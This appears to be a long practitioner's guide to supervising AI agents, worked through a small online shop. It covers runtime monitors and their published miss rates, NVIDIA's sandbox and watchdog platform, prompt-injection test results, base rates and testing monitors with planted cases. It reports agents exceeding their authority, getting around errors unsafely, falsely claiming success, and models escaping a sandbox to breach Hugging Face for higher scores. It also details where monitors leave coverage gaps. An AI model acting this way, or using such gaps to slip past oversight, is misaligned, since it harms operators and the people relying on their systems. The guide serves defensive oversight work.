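The monitor blocks a call that breaks an explicit rule or uses a tool outside the allow-list, and it tells the agent which rule the call broke. When the agent crosses a behavioural threshold, the monitor holds the call instead of blocking it, because an unusually long task may still be legitimate. It prompts the agent to reread the original request and consider whether the action is necessary. If the agent decides that it is, it can propose the call again.

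After each such hold, the monitor multiplies that threshold by 1.5. Suppose 95% of the shop's past erasure tasks took at most 12 tool calls. The monitor would hold the 13th call and raise the threshold to 18, then hold the 19th and raise it to 27. Without these increases, it would interrupt a long but legitimate task at every call after the 12th.

The disadvantage is that a behavioural threshold rises, reaching about five times its starting value after four holds, so it does not set a fixed limit. By contrast, each stage of Marín and Chaudhary's system can only tighten a limit, since an attacker might otherwise induce the system to relax it. Their caution seems right for irreversible actions in production systems. Du and colleagues designed the holds for automated tests with no person present, and they expect a system with users to ask those users instead. An operator could also set a fixed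 total limit on destructive calls, which RATION does not raise.

Du and colleagues tested RATION mainly against prompt injection, on four collections of simulated tasks.

| Test collection | Attacks that succeed without a defence | With RATION | Tasks completed without attacks or a defence | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
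| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

DTap is the hardest of the four, and about one attack in six still succeeded on it. The near-zero results come from tests with GPT-4.1, an older model that the researchers chose partly because enough attacks on it succeed to measure a difference. RATION's main advantage over the 13 other defences compared is that the agent remains useful. A simple filter on the available tools cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 69.1% with RATION.

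The explicit rules produced most of the reduction in successful attacks. In the telecom part of DTap, they reduced the attack success rate from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the allow-list reduced it further to 6.4%. The behavioural thresholds, the more novel part, did not change that rate. On AgentDyn, the thresholds lowered the attack success rate from 5.9% to 1.4%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. The fall in task completion may be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

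When Du and colleagues used attacks tailored to RATION, up to 15.7% succeeded in the telecom tasks. After they protected the tool descriptions that the agent reads, 1.2% of tailored attacks succeeded. Operators should therefore control changes to these descriptions as strictly as changes to code.

In a smaller experiment with no attacker, an agent requested a web page and got a "not found" error. Without a defence, it did something unsafe to get around the error in 83.3% of runs, such as searching beyond what the user had authorised. RATION reduced this to zero, and the best of the other defences to 25.0%. The PocketOS deletion also began with an ordinary error that the agent tried to fix, so this result may matter more to operators than some results from the larger experiments. However, it covers only a narrow type of error.

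RATION also adds relatively little computation, because only the Provisioner needs extra model calls. In the telecom tasks, it increased the amount of text the models processed by about a third.

RATION's designers ran all these tests themselves, in simulated environments. RATION also fits the shop's task poorly, because it trusts the user's request and treats everything the agent reads later as potentially hostile. If the standing instruction is to process the erasure requests in the inbox, it contains no customer number, so the Provisioner cannot write a rule about one. If a clerk typed "erase customer 48213", the Provisioner would write that rule, and RATION would block the erasure of 51907. But the clerk would first have to find the customer number, which is part of the work the shop wanted the agent to do.

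The rules also depend on how precisely the tools are defined. The monitor can check much less when a tool accepts any database command than when it deletes a single customer's record by customer number.

### NVIDIA's platform and the Hugging Face claim

NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had escaped from test environments. The platform combines OpenShell, an open-source runtime for agents, with Sentry, a watchdog that runs on separate hardware.

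OpenShell acts as both a sandbox and a policy engine. According to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, the operator defines which files, networks, tools, processes and credentials an agent may use, and OpenShell checks these limits before the agent starts and enforces them as it works. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* reports that OpenShell permits nothing by default.

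Justin Boitano, NVIDIA's vice-president for enterprise AI, says developers can use OpenShell to formally verify that an agent has enough authority for its job and no more. Formal verification can prove what a policy permits, but someone still has to work out what the job requires. In ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026), Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, calls the platform a step in the right direction but says that choosing a good policy and giving an agent the minimum access remain difficult.

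Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In the design NVIDIA (2026) presented at launch, this processor sits on the server's only path to the AI model. An agent that broke out of its sandbox and took over the server would still depend on a connection that the server's software does not control.

In a post of 21 October, NVIDIA (2026) describes how Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic, checks its requests against rules and can use AI models to look for unusual behaviour. Sentry also inspects the server's memory, but according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it extracts information only from kernel structures, which are the operating system's own records. This inspection could help reveal an unexpected program on the server, but it would not reveal that the agent had confused two customers.

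NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine a suspicious agent within milliseconds. That is presumably its response time after it has identified a problem. An operator would also want to know how often it fails to identify one. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* calls it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect every unwanted activity. The article also notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that supervises them.

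The company's boldest claim concerns the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During a capability test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Parhar (2026) writes in *Why the OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Changes the Conversation on Agentic AI Security* that nobody told the models to do this, and that they had reasoned that Hugging Face held answers that would improve their scores.

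CNA's *Nvidia releases AI safety software* reports that the tools "would have stopped" the attack, but it quotes Boitano as saying only that, "from what we know", the platform "could have stopped the breach" if laboratories had used it early on for evaluating models. On this account, the platform had to be in use at OpenAI, and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by installing it.

The claim is plausible, since a second barrier on separate hardware could reasonably address a flaw in the first. But OpenAI's sandbox was also supposed to contain the models, and it failed because of an unknown flaw. Neither CNA nor ITPro mentions a reconstruction of the attack or an independent test of the claim, and no such test appears to be public as of October 2026. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the claim. It sells the hardware and, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system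 designed to stop AI agents from going awry*, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion. Boitano did not comment on whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to monitor their training runs with the system. An operator should treat the claim as a hypothesis about laboratories' test environments.

The claim has even less bearing on the shop, whose agent has permission to work in production. Sentry might stop the agent from reaching another company's servers, but the agent could erase the wrong Anna Berg's data without crossing any boundary. Sentry also needs supported hardware, as Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* notes, and the shop may not have it. Organisations can adopt parts of the platform separately, so the shop could still try OpenShell.

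### Matching the tools to the damage

An operator that put every supervisory tool in front of every call would use a lot of resources to supervise stock queries. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests basing the robustness of controls on the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed workflow. People from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the report.

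The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a person. It recommends controls before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

The shop's 800 daily reads of orders and stock need little beyond the sandbox, a permit and the log. For the 150 reads of customers' names and addresses, a same-day review would come too late to undo a leak, so the policy engine should limit these reads to the current task and cap the number of records per hour.

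Partnership on AI lists overwriting data as irreversible, and in many systems it is. The shop can restore overwritten data from its change history, so after-the-fact monitoring is enough for the 48 daily corrections and merges, provided it runs before the parcels leave. A midnight review would be easier to schedule but much less useful, because the parcels would already have left.

The two erasures justify nearly every supervisory tool: a permit for one customer per call, a model-based monitor, a person's approval and the 48-hour hold. The guidance from AWS and SANS likewise recommends sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is, and letting low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high. If the shop ran the model-based monitor only on the 50 calls a day that change or delete data, it would need one-twentieth as many checks as it would to cover all 1,000.

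An operator should find out where in an action's path a second product works before buying it. VentureBeat describes a CrowdStrike product that works inside the OpenShell sandbox and a Cisco product that works at the edge of the network, so each can catch things the other has no access to. Two products that apply similar rules at the same point are likely to miss the same things.

### Risks that the tools add

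Supervisory tools need extensive access themselves. A credential broker holds the keys to every system the agent uses, and Sentry decrypts traffic and inspects memory. A flaw in such a tool could expose more than the agent could reach. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, reports that the security firm Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit in 2025 that let software escape from its container, the isolated environment it ran in. The toolkit is a different product from OpenShell and Sentry, but the flaw shows that software meant to isolate programs can fail to contain them. The operator should list the tools in the same inventory as the agent, with their credentials, their update process and the people who can change their rules.

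A tool in the path of an action can also break down. If it fails closed, no calls get through and the agent stops. At the shop, staff could no longer look up orders through the agent, an inconvenience the shop could tolerate. A fault on a server's only path to its model could stop every agent on that server.

Stopping an agent suddenly can leave work half done. The guidance from AWS and SANS recommends containing an agent by revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing connections, disabling its tools and restricting its data access all at once. If the agent were stopped after erasing two of a customer's three accounts, the shop would need a record of where it stopped. Otherwise, the shop might tell the customer that all her data had been erased.

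If a tool fails open, calls continue without the check, possibly without anyone noticing. RATION partly fails open. When the Provisioner twice returns an unusable task category, RATION permits every available tool, applies its most generous thresholds and drops the explicit rules, which provided most of the protection in the tests. When only the explicit rules are unusable, it continues without them. This default keeps an automated test running, but the operator should change it for an agent that can delete customer records.

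The choice can differ from action to action. When the policy engine is down, the shop might let stock queries continue, provided an engineer gets an alert, but refuse any action that changes data. It should then switch the engine off on a test copy and check what happens, because a vendor's default may differ from what the customer assumed.

Logs create a risk even when every tool works. The AWS and SANS specialists want companies to keep every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. At the shop, that storage would fill up with names, addresses and emails, creating a second copy of the customer list that someone could steal. It would also defeat the purpose of the erasures, because after the agent had erased the right Anna Berg from the database and the backups, her email and her address would remain in the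 uneditable log. The shop could log customer numbers instead of names, restrict who may read the log, and keep entries unalterable only until a fixed date, when the system deletes them.

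## Measuring what the tools miss

Even with every tool in place, the online shop's agent will sometimes delete the wrong customer's data or send a parcel to the wrong address. The shop can estimate how often this will happen and use the same calculation to find which weakness in its supervision allows the most harm.

### Estimating the harm that remains

The estimate is a single formula:

*harmful actions remaining = harmful actions attempted × (1 − coverage × detection rate × share stopped in time)*

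- Harmful actions attempted are those the agent would complete if nothing intervened.
- Coverage is the share of these that a monitor examines. A request sent outside the agent's approved tools, as at PocketOS, may escape it.
- The detection rate is the share of the examined harmful actions that the monitor flags.
- The share stopped in time is the share of the flagged actions that a person or program halts or reverses before the damage becomes permanent.

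The formula multiplies the three shares because supervision prevents harm only when all three steps succeed.

The inputs in this example are invented. A shop's agent makes 50 changes a day, or 18,250 a year. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the agent attempts about 18 harmful changes a year. Suppose the monitor examines 98% of them and flags 90% of those it examines, and the shop stops 80% of the flagged ones in time. Supervision then prevents 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 71%, of the harmful changes, leaving about 5 a year.

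Most of those five are caught too late. On average, 0.4 a year bypass the monitor, 1.8 pass through it without an alarm, and 3.2 raise an alarm after the parcel has left. A monitor that flagged 95% would reduce the total only from 5.4 to 4.7. If the shop reviewed changes earlier in the day and so stopped 95% of flagged changes in time, the total would fall to 3.0, possibly at no cost.

The number of harmful changes attempted is the least certain input. If 1 change in 300 were harmful, about 18 a year would remain after supervision, but if the rate were 1 in 3,000, fewer than 2 would. An employee could check past changes against the original emails and orders, but a month has only 1,500 changes. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, she should expect to find one or two harmful ones, and finding none or three would not be surprising. Ziosi and colleagues list estimating likelihood and severity among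 the open problems of AI risk management. A small shop will not solve that problem with a month of data, but it can run the calculation with a low, a middle and a high value for the rate.

Even if the inputs are exactly right, the actual number will vary by chance from year to year. With an average of about 5 a year, it would fall between 2 and 10 in roughly 19 years out of 20, so a single low year is weak evidence that supervision has improved.

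### Why the average hides the worst losses

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines risk as expected loss, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The shop can approximate this by multiplying the number of harmful actions that remain by the average damage per action.

Suppose 499 out of 500 remaining harmful changes cost the shop $60 each, for a replacement parcel and an apology. The other is a faulty correction that misdirects a whole day's parcels in December and costs $500,000. The average loss is about $1,060 per change, so five such changes a year give an expected annual loss of about $5,300. But the shop would lose only about $300 in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year it would lose half a million dollars and might have to close.

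An expected loss of $5,300 a year might be cheaper than another control, but the operator should also write down the largest plausible loss and whether it could survive that loss. Running the estimate separately for each row of the inventory helps, because the detection rate for wrong addresses is a poor guide to the rate for wrong erasures. Rare, expensive actions also provide the fewest examples for testing a monitor, so their detection rate is usually the least certain.

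In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it published a study of real use that graded harm by severity. An AI model scored sessions from 0 (a reversible change to a local file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Of the auto mode sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, 2.4% contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. This confirms that serious harm does get past the monitor, but 2.4% is not the rate for all sessions, because the flagged sessions are a selected group.

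### False alarms and base rates

A monitor that flags every call has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Suppose the shop's monitor examines all 1,000 daily calls and has a false alarm rate of 2%, which produces about 20 false alarms a day. The agent attempts a harmful change once every 20 days, and the monitor misses some of these attempts, so a real alarm arrives about every 23 days and roughly 1 alarm in 450 is real.

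The cause is the base rate, the share of all calls that are harmful. Here it is 1 in 20,000, so even a small error rate on the other 19,999 produces many false alarms for each harmful call. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of monitors that work from an agent's visible actions, calls high false alarm rates impractical because the alarms would overwhelm more expensive forms of oversight. At the shop, the more expensive oversight is an employee's working time.

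Examining fewer calls reduces false alarms. If the monitor examines only the 50 daily changes, the same 2% rate gives one false alarm a day, and about 1 alarm in 24 is real. Only the policy engine's limits then constrain the shop's 950 daily reads, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

The shop could also use a monitor with a lower false alarm rate, but such a monitor usually misses more harmful actions. Anthropic built auto mode's monitor in two stages and published its error rates. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. It flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of real harmful actions. The second stage reviews only the flagged calls, reasoning step by step. With both stages running, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, and the share of real harmful actions missed rose to 17%.

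If the same rates held at the shop, then with the second stage added, the tool would raise about 80 fewer false alarms a day on 1,000 calls and miss about two more harmful changes a year. Most operators would accept that. For the two daily erasures, the shop could use the first stage alone, because its 8.5% false alarm rate on two calls a day would produce only about one false alarm every six days.

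How much a false alarm disrupts work also depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way, so the only disruption is one retry. A false alarm that goes to an employee is much more disruptive.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

Suppose the shop adds a second tool. If it stops 90% of harmful actions and its failures are independent of the first tool's, about 0.5 of the 5 remaining harmful changes a year get past both. If it stops only 30% of what the first tool let through, about 3.5 get past both, seven times as many.

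The probability that both tools miss an action is the probability that the first misses it, multiplied by the probability that the second misses it *given that the first did*. Vendors rarely know this second probability for a customer's combination of tools, and it cannot be calculated from the tools' overall detection rates. For example, two monitors might each flag about 90% of harmful actions, while the second flags 97% of what the first caught and only 30% of what it missed.

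Anthropic's August study is a rare test of human reviewers and a monitor on the same commands. The company had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's commands, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The monitor missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, so if their failures had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6. Perhaps some commands were harder for both people and the monitor to recognize as dangerous.

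Tools can miss the same action for several reasons.

Two monitors built on the same AI model are likely to misinterpret a request in the same way, and the agent may share the weakness. Anthropic's monitor, for example, is a Claude model supervising a Claude agent. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision, but it could still misinterpret the user's words exactly as the agent did.

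If the shop logs customer numbers instead of names to protect privacy, an entry may contain only "erase customer 51907". Two monitors that work from the same log cannot detect that the other Anna Berg sent the email, however different their designs.

The shop's policy engine and its daily check of pending erasures might both apply the same mistaken rule, that a matching email address proves an account belongs to the sender. If the agent once saved Anna Berg's address on the wrong account, both checks would approve erasing that account.

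The results also depend on how the operator connects the tools. If either tool can block an action alone, adding a second catches more harmful actions but also raises more false alarms. If both must flag an action to block it, as in Anthropic's two stages, the second can cancel a correct alarm but cannot catch a harmful action the first missed.

The shop can measure the dependence between the two tools' misses by running both on the same test cases and counting the cases both miss. This takes many cases. If the first tool misses 10 out of 100 and the second catches 3 of those 10, the second tool's true catch rate on cases the first misses could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

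### Testing a monitor with planted cases

At 18 harmful changes a year, the shop would wait more than five years for 100 real examples. It can get them sooner by planting test cases, which are harmful actions that a tester inserts into copies of real work. A test at the shop might go as follows:

1. A tester takes 100 past tasks and makes the proposed action wrong. One erases the other Anna Berg, another merges two different customers' orders.
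2. She runs them on a test copy of the database, along the same path that live calls take. Feeding them straight to the monitor would measure its detection rate but not its coverage.
3. She mixes them with harmless tasks, so that the same test measures false alarms.
4. She records which cases the monitor flags, and whether each alarm would have come early enough to prevent the damage.

If the monitor flags 90 of the 100, its true detection rate on cases of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Over that range, the shop's estimate of remaining harmful changes falls from about 6.4 a year to 4.8. Even catching all 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 96%. False alarm rates are uncertain in the same way. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), which tests a security gate for agents, calculates that zero false alarms in 10,000 trials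 is still compatible with a rate of about 1 in 2,600. The shop makes 2,600 calls in under three days.

These ranges assume that the cases are independent. If the tester writes ten mistakes and makes ten slightly different versions of each, she has 100 cases but little more evidence than ten cases would give.

The tester also has to decide which actions were harmful without consulting the monitor, or the monitor's detection rate will be 100% by definition. *Architectural Obsolescence* uses a separate classifier that counts everything the gate would flag, plus many looser variants. This is better than relying on the gate's own flags, but it still misses harm that fits neither set of patterns.

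Some test cases should stay hidden from whoever adjusts a monitor, because passing a test it was adjusted to pass reveals little about how it will handle new cases. After Anthropic improved the monitor in auto mode using one set of synthetic attacks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never had access to. The monitor now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

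Mistakes planted to test a monitor may be too easy to catch. Testers plant the mistakes they can think of, and the monitor's designers have often thought of the same ones. Testers also tend to choose clear-cut cases so that nobody can dispute the right answer, whereas real mistakes are often ambiguous. An agent can also behave differently when watched.

Real examples avoid the artificiality but have their own bias. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 real actions in which an agent at the company exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The company found these actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a monitor to catch.

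Examining individual misses can be more useful than knowing the percentage. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anna Berg's email poses the same problem, because she did ask for an erasure. The monitor has to check whether her request covers this account, and Anthropic's design would make that difficult because it withholds the agent's search results from the monitor to protect it against hidden instructions. If the agent picks a target that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell where it came from.

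### Published tests of monitors

*AgentDoG 1.5*, published in May 2026 by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a family of small AI models that judge whether the record of an agent's run contains an unsafe action. The laboratory compared them with larger general models on two collections of records, R-Judge and the newer ATBench. ATBench contains 1,000 synthetic records, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, with an average of nine turns each. A record counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, and as safe if the agent noticed the risk and handled it properly.

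The false alarm rates in this table follow from the detection rates and the share of flagged records that were really unsafe.

| Monitor | Correct verdicts, R-Judge | Correct verdicts, ATBench | Detection rate, ATBench | False alarm rate, ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 73.7% | 87.1% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.8% | 23% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 92.2% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 35% |
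| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B-U | 90.4% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 19% |

The 4B-U model also learned to identify the cause and type of each failure, which apparently improved its overall verdicts. It had the best ATBench score in the table but still missed about a quarter of the unsafe records. Some safety filters did far worse, including Qwen3-Guard, which caught about two of the unsafe records (0.4%).

All four monitors were at least 12 percentage points less accurate on ATBench than on R-Judge. An operator that saw only the R-Judge results would have thought its monitor nearly perfect. The ATBench results may also overstate AgentDoG's accuracy, because the laboratory generated its training data with an extended version of the process that produced ATBench. The laboratory also discarded synthetic records whose labels did not match the visible behaviour, which makes the labels more reliable but probably removes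 some of the ambiguous cases that an operator would meet.

Half of ATBench's records are unsafe, and at that base rate about 80% of the 4B-U model's alarms are correct. If the model had the same error rates on the shop's 50 daily changes, it would raise more than nine false alarms a day, and only about 1 alarm in 250 would be correct. A vendor that advertises the share of correct alarms should also give the base rate in its test.

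*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. It covers recorded runs from two collections of tasks, 9,876 from tau2-bench and 1,879 from AppWorld. In tau2-bench, false claims of success made up between 3% and 48% of failures, depending on the type of task. AI models acting as judges were poor at spotting these claims. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers that count distinctive words found four to eight times as many as the best AI judge, and they ran about 3,300 times faster.

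Buying the simple classifier is reasonable for sorting records, but the study recommends checking the system's actual state directly where the stakes are higher. If the shop's agent reports that it has erased all three of a customer's accounts, a database query can establish whether any are left, without a monitor having to judge how convincing the report sounds.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed independent test of a monitor in commercial use, in this case auto mode. The researchers gave a Claude agent 128 system administration requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they identified the target, how many items they could cover and how risky the setting was. A fixed rule for each request determined which items the agent had permission to touch. Everything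 ran in isolated containers, and an AI model compared each action with the rule. A person who rechecked 50 of these verdicts agreed with 44.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were harmful. The monitor examined 91 of the harmful actions (64% coverage) and blocked 27 of those (a 30% detection rate). Auto mode therefore missed 115 of the 142 harmful actions, or 81%. The margin of error is about 74% to 87%, which accounts for several actions often coming from the same request.

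The coverage gap arose because auto mode was designed not to examine edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that developers can review and reverse them through version control. In the test, some of these files held the live state of the system, so editing them had real effects. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent used the most convenient tool and was not trying to evade the monitor. Their containers may have exaggerated the gap, since many companies would not keep live state in a project folder. Operators can check whether their own project folders contain any.

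Even among the actions it examined, the monitor missed most of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no monitor.

Tests of this one product have produced very different figures:

| Test of auto mode in 2026 | Harmful actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
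| Clearly dangerous planted commands (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of agents exceeding their authority (Anthropic, March) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous administration tasks, examined actions only (Ji and colleagues, April) | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous administration tasks, all actions (Ji and colleagues, April) | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic changed the monitor between March and August, but most of the spread probably comes from the test cases. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The shop's problem, two customers with the same name, looks more like their test than like a data leak. If the detection rate were 30% instead of 90% and the other inputs stayed the same, the shop would have 14 harmful changes a year left instead of 5.

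### When the figures go out of date

A detection rate describes one monitor, one agent and one kind of work at the time of the test. It can go out of date after a model update, or when the work changes but the software doesn't, as it would if the shop also asked its agent to issue refunds. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on testing agents and related systems, adds that an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates memory, and argues that operators should gather new evidence after deployment. Only 14 of the 262 papers deal mainly with whether results stay valid over time, compared with 105 on agents' behaviour, so operators have little research to help them decide how often to retest.

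The shop could rerun its planted cases whenever a vendor updates the agent's model or the monitor, and whenever the agent gets a new tool or type of task. It should also add cases for the new work. However, some changes, including changes in customers' habits, happen without notice.

A statistical method can be used between tests to monitor for such changes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate a system's error rate from a few cases that a person has checked and many that an AI model has judged. The AI model's judgments are easy to collect but may be biased, and the checked cases are used to correct that bias.

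Suppose the agent makes 350 changes in a week. An employee checks a random 50 for mistakes of any size, including misspelled street names, and an AI model reviews all 350. The model flags 6% of the 300 changes the employee didn't check as wrong. It flags 3 of the 50 the employee did check, or 6%, but the employee finds only one mistake, or 2%. The model therefore overstates the error rate by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the week is 6% − 4%, or 2%.

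The method then compares the average error rate since launch with a baseline from a period when the agent worked well. It does not compare the two estimates directly. It calculates a lower bound for the current average and an upper bound for the baseline, and raises an alarm only if

*lower bound on average since launch > upper bound on baseline + tolerated increase*

The operator chooses how large an increase to tolerate and what probability of a false alarm to accept, for example 5%. That 5% is the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts and however often the operator checks the results. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated on each day's data, would raise about 18 false alarms in a year when nothing had changed. The limit on false alarms holds even if the AI model judges badly, but bad judgments widen the bounds and delay justified alarms.

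The employee must choose the 50 changes at random, because checking only the suspicious ones would distort the correction. The method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that a real deterioration will be detected quickly, and averaging since launch can delay detection. If the error rate is 2% for 300 days and then jumps to 6%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 3%. It therefore seems sensible to restart the average after every known update, although each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task, so its performance on agents' actions is still unknown.

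*E-valuator* (2025) applies a similar guarantee to single runs. It uses another model's scores for each step of an agent's run to flag runs likely to end in a wrong result, while limiting the probability of flagging a successful one. This could help the shop stop a task midway, whereas the average since launch shows only a general decline.

Neither method can provide much information about very rare harm. The simplest bound that Zhang and colleagues describe adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured baseline, where n is the number of checked cases and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. With 1,500 checked changes and δ at 2.5%, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, or 35 times the shop's assumed rate of harmful changes. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter bound in their own method, but 1,500 changes would still include only one or two harmful ones. The shop can use continuous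 estimation to notice when small mistakes become more common, which may be an early sign of trouble, but it will still depend mostly on planted cases for wrong erasures.

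## What people can approve, review and stop in time

The shop's employees can approve an action before the agent carries it out, review it afterwards, or stop the agent and repair the damage. Each of these takes working time, and the damage may become permanent before anyone can repair it.

Security guidance uses three terms for how a person is involved in an agent's work. A human is in the loop if an action has to wait for that person's approval. A human is on the loop if the agent acts without waiting but someone watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop if nobody follows the work as it happens, though someone may read the records later. These terms fit single actions better than whole agents. With the same agent, the shop can have a person in the loop for erasures, on the loop for address corrections and out of the loop for stock queries.

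A person on the loop also needs enough time to intervene, which nobody would have had during the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### Approving before an action

We assume that an employee needs three minutes to approve a change and five minutes to investigate an alarm. For the alarm counts below, we also assume that the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls.

| Task | Number a day | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
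|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Approve only the erasures | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Check alarms when the monitor examines all 1,000 calls | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Check alarms when the monitor examines only the 50 changes | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Approving every change and checking 20 alarms takes 250 minutes, more than half of an eight-hour day. That could easily cancel out the time the agent saves. Approving the erasures and checking one alarm takes 11 minutes.

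Three minutes is probably too short to check an erasure. To tell the two Anna Bergs apart, the employee has to open the email, compare both accounts and perhaps write back to the customer. At 15 minutes each, checking the two erasures would take half an hour a day, which the shop can spare, but checking all 50 changes would take twelve and a half hours.

Approval also delays the work. An erasure can wait until the afternoon, but if an address correction is still awaiting approval when the parcel leaves, the parcel goes to the wrong place, just as it would after a bad correction.

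Approval is worth its cost if

*chance of harm × share of harmful actions the approver catches × loss avoided > cost of the approver's time and of the delay*

Suppose the employee costs the shop $30 an hour, so a three-minute review costs $1.50. If 1 change in 1,000 is harmful and she catches half of the harmful ones, approval pays for itself only when a harmful change would cost more than $3,000. A misdirected parcel costs $60. The agent is more likely to get erasures wrong. If 1 in 100 is wrong, the threshold falls to $300, and permanently losing a customer's whole record could plausibly cost that much.

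If the shop can undo a bad change tomorrow, blocking it today saves only the work of undoing it and any harm done overnight. It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are costly or irreversible. The number of records matters too. A faulty correction to one order does little harm, but one to a whole day's parcels could threaten the business, so the policy engine could send any change to more than five orders to a person for approval.

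According to Cybersecurity Dive, the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommends human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Deletion may be irreversible, and so may outbound traffic, because nobody can recall leaked data. After a reset, the system usually comes back, but everyone who was using it is interrupted.

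The shop has already removed the agent's permission to delete tables and blocked outside addresses, so nobody has to approve requests to do either. Other operators would find outbound traffic harder to restrict. An agent that reads web pages opens connections all day, and a person could not sensibly approve each one but could approve each new destination once and leave the rest to the policy engine.

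Software has to enforce the approval step, or the step may never trigger, as happened with Kiro according to press accounts. At the shop, the credential broker could withhold the login for an erasure until the approval is on record.

### Whether people notice a bad request

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from reviewing many requests that are nearly all harmless. Both get worse when the agent rarely makes mistakes. If 1 change in 1,000 is harmful, an employee who reviews 50 changes a day will see a harmful one about once every 20 days, and the harmless changes in between give her little reason to keep reading carefully.

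In Anthropic's August 2026 study, paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among an agent's requests, far fewer than the monitor caught.

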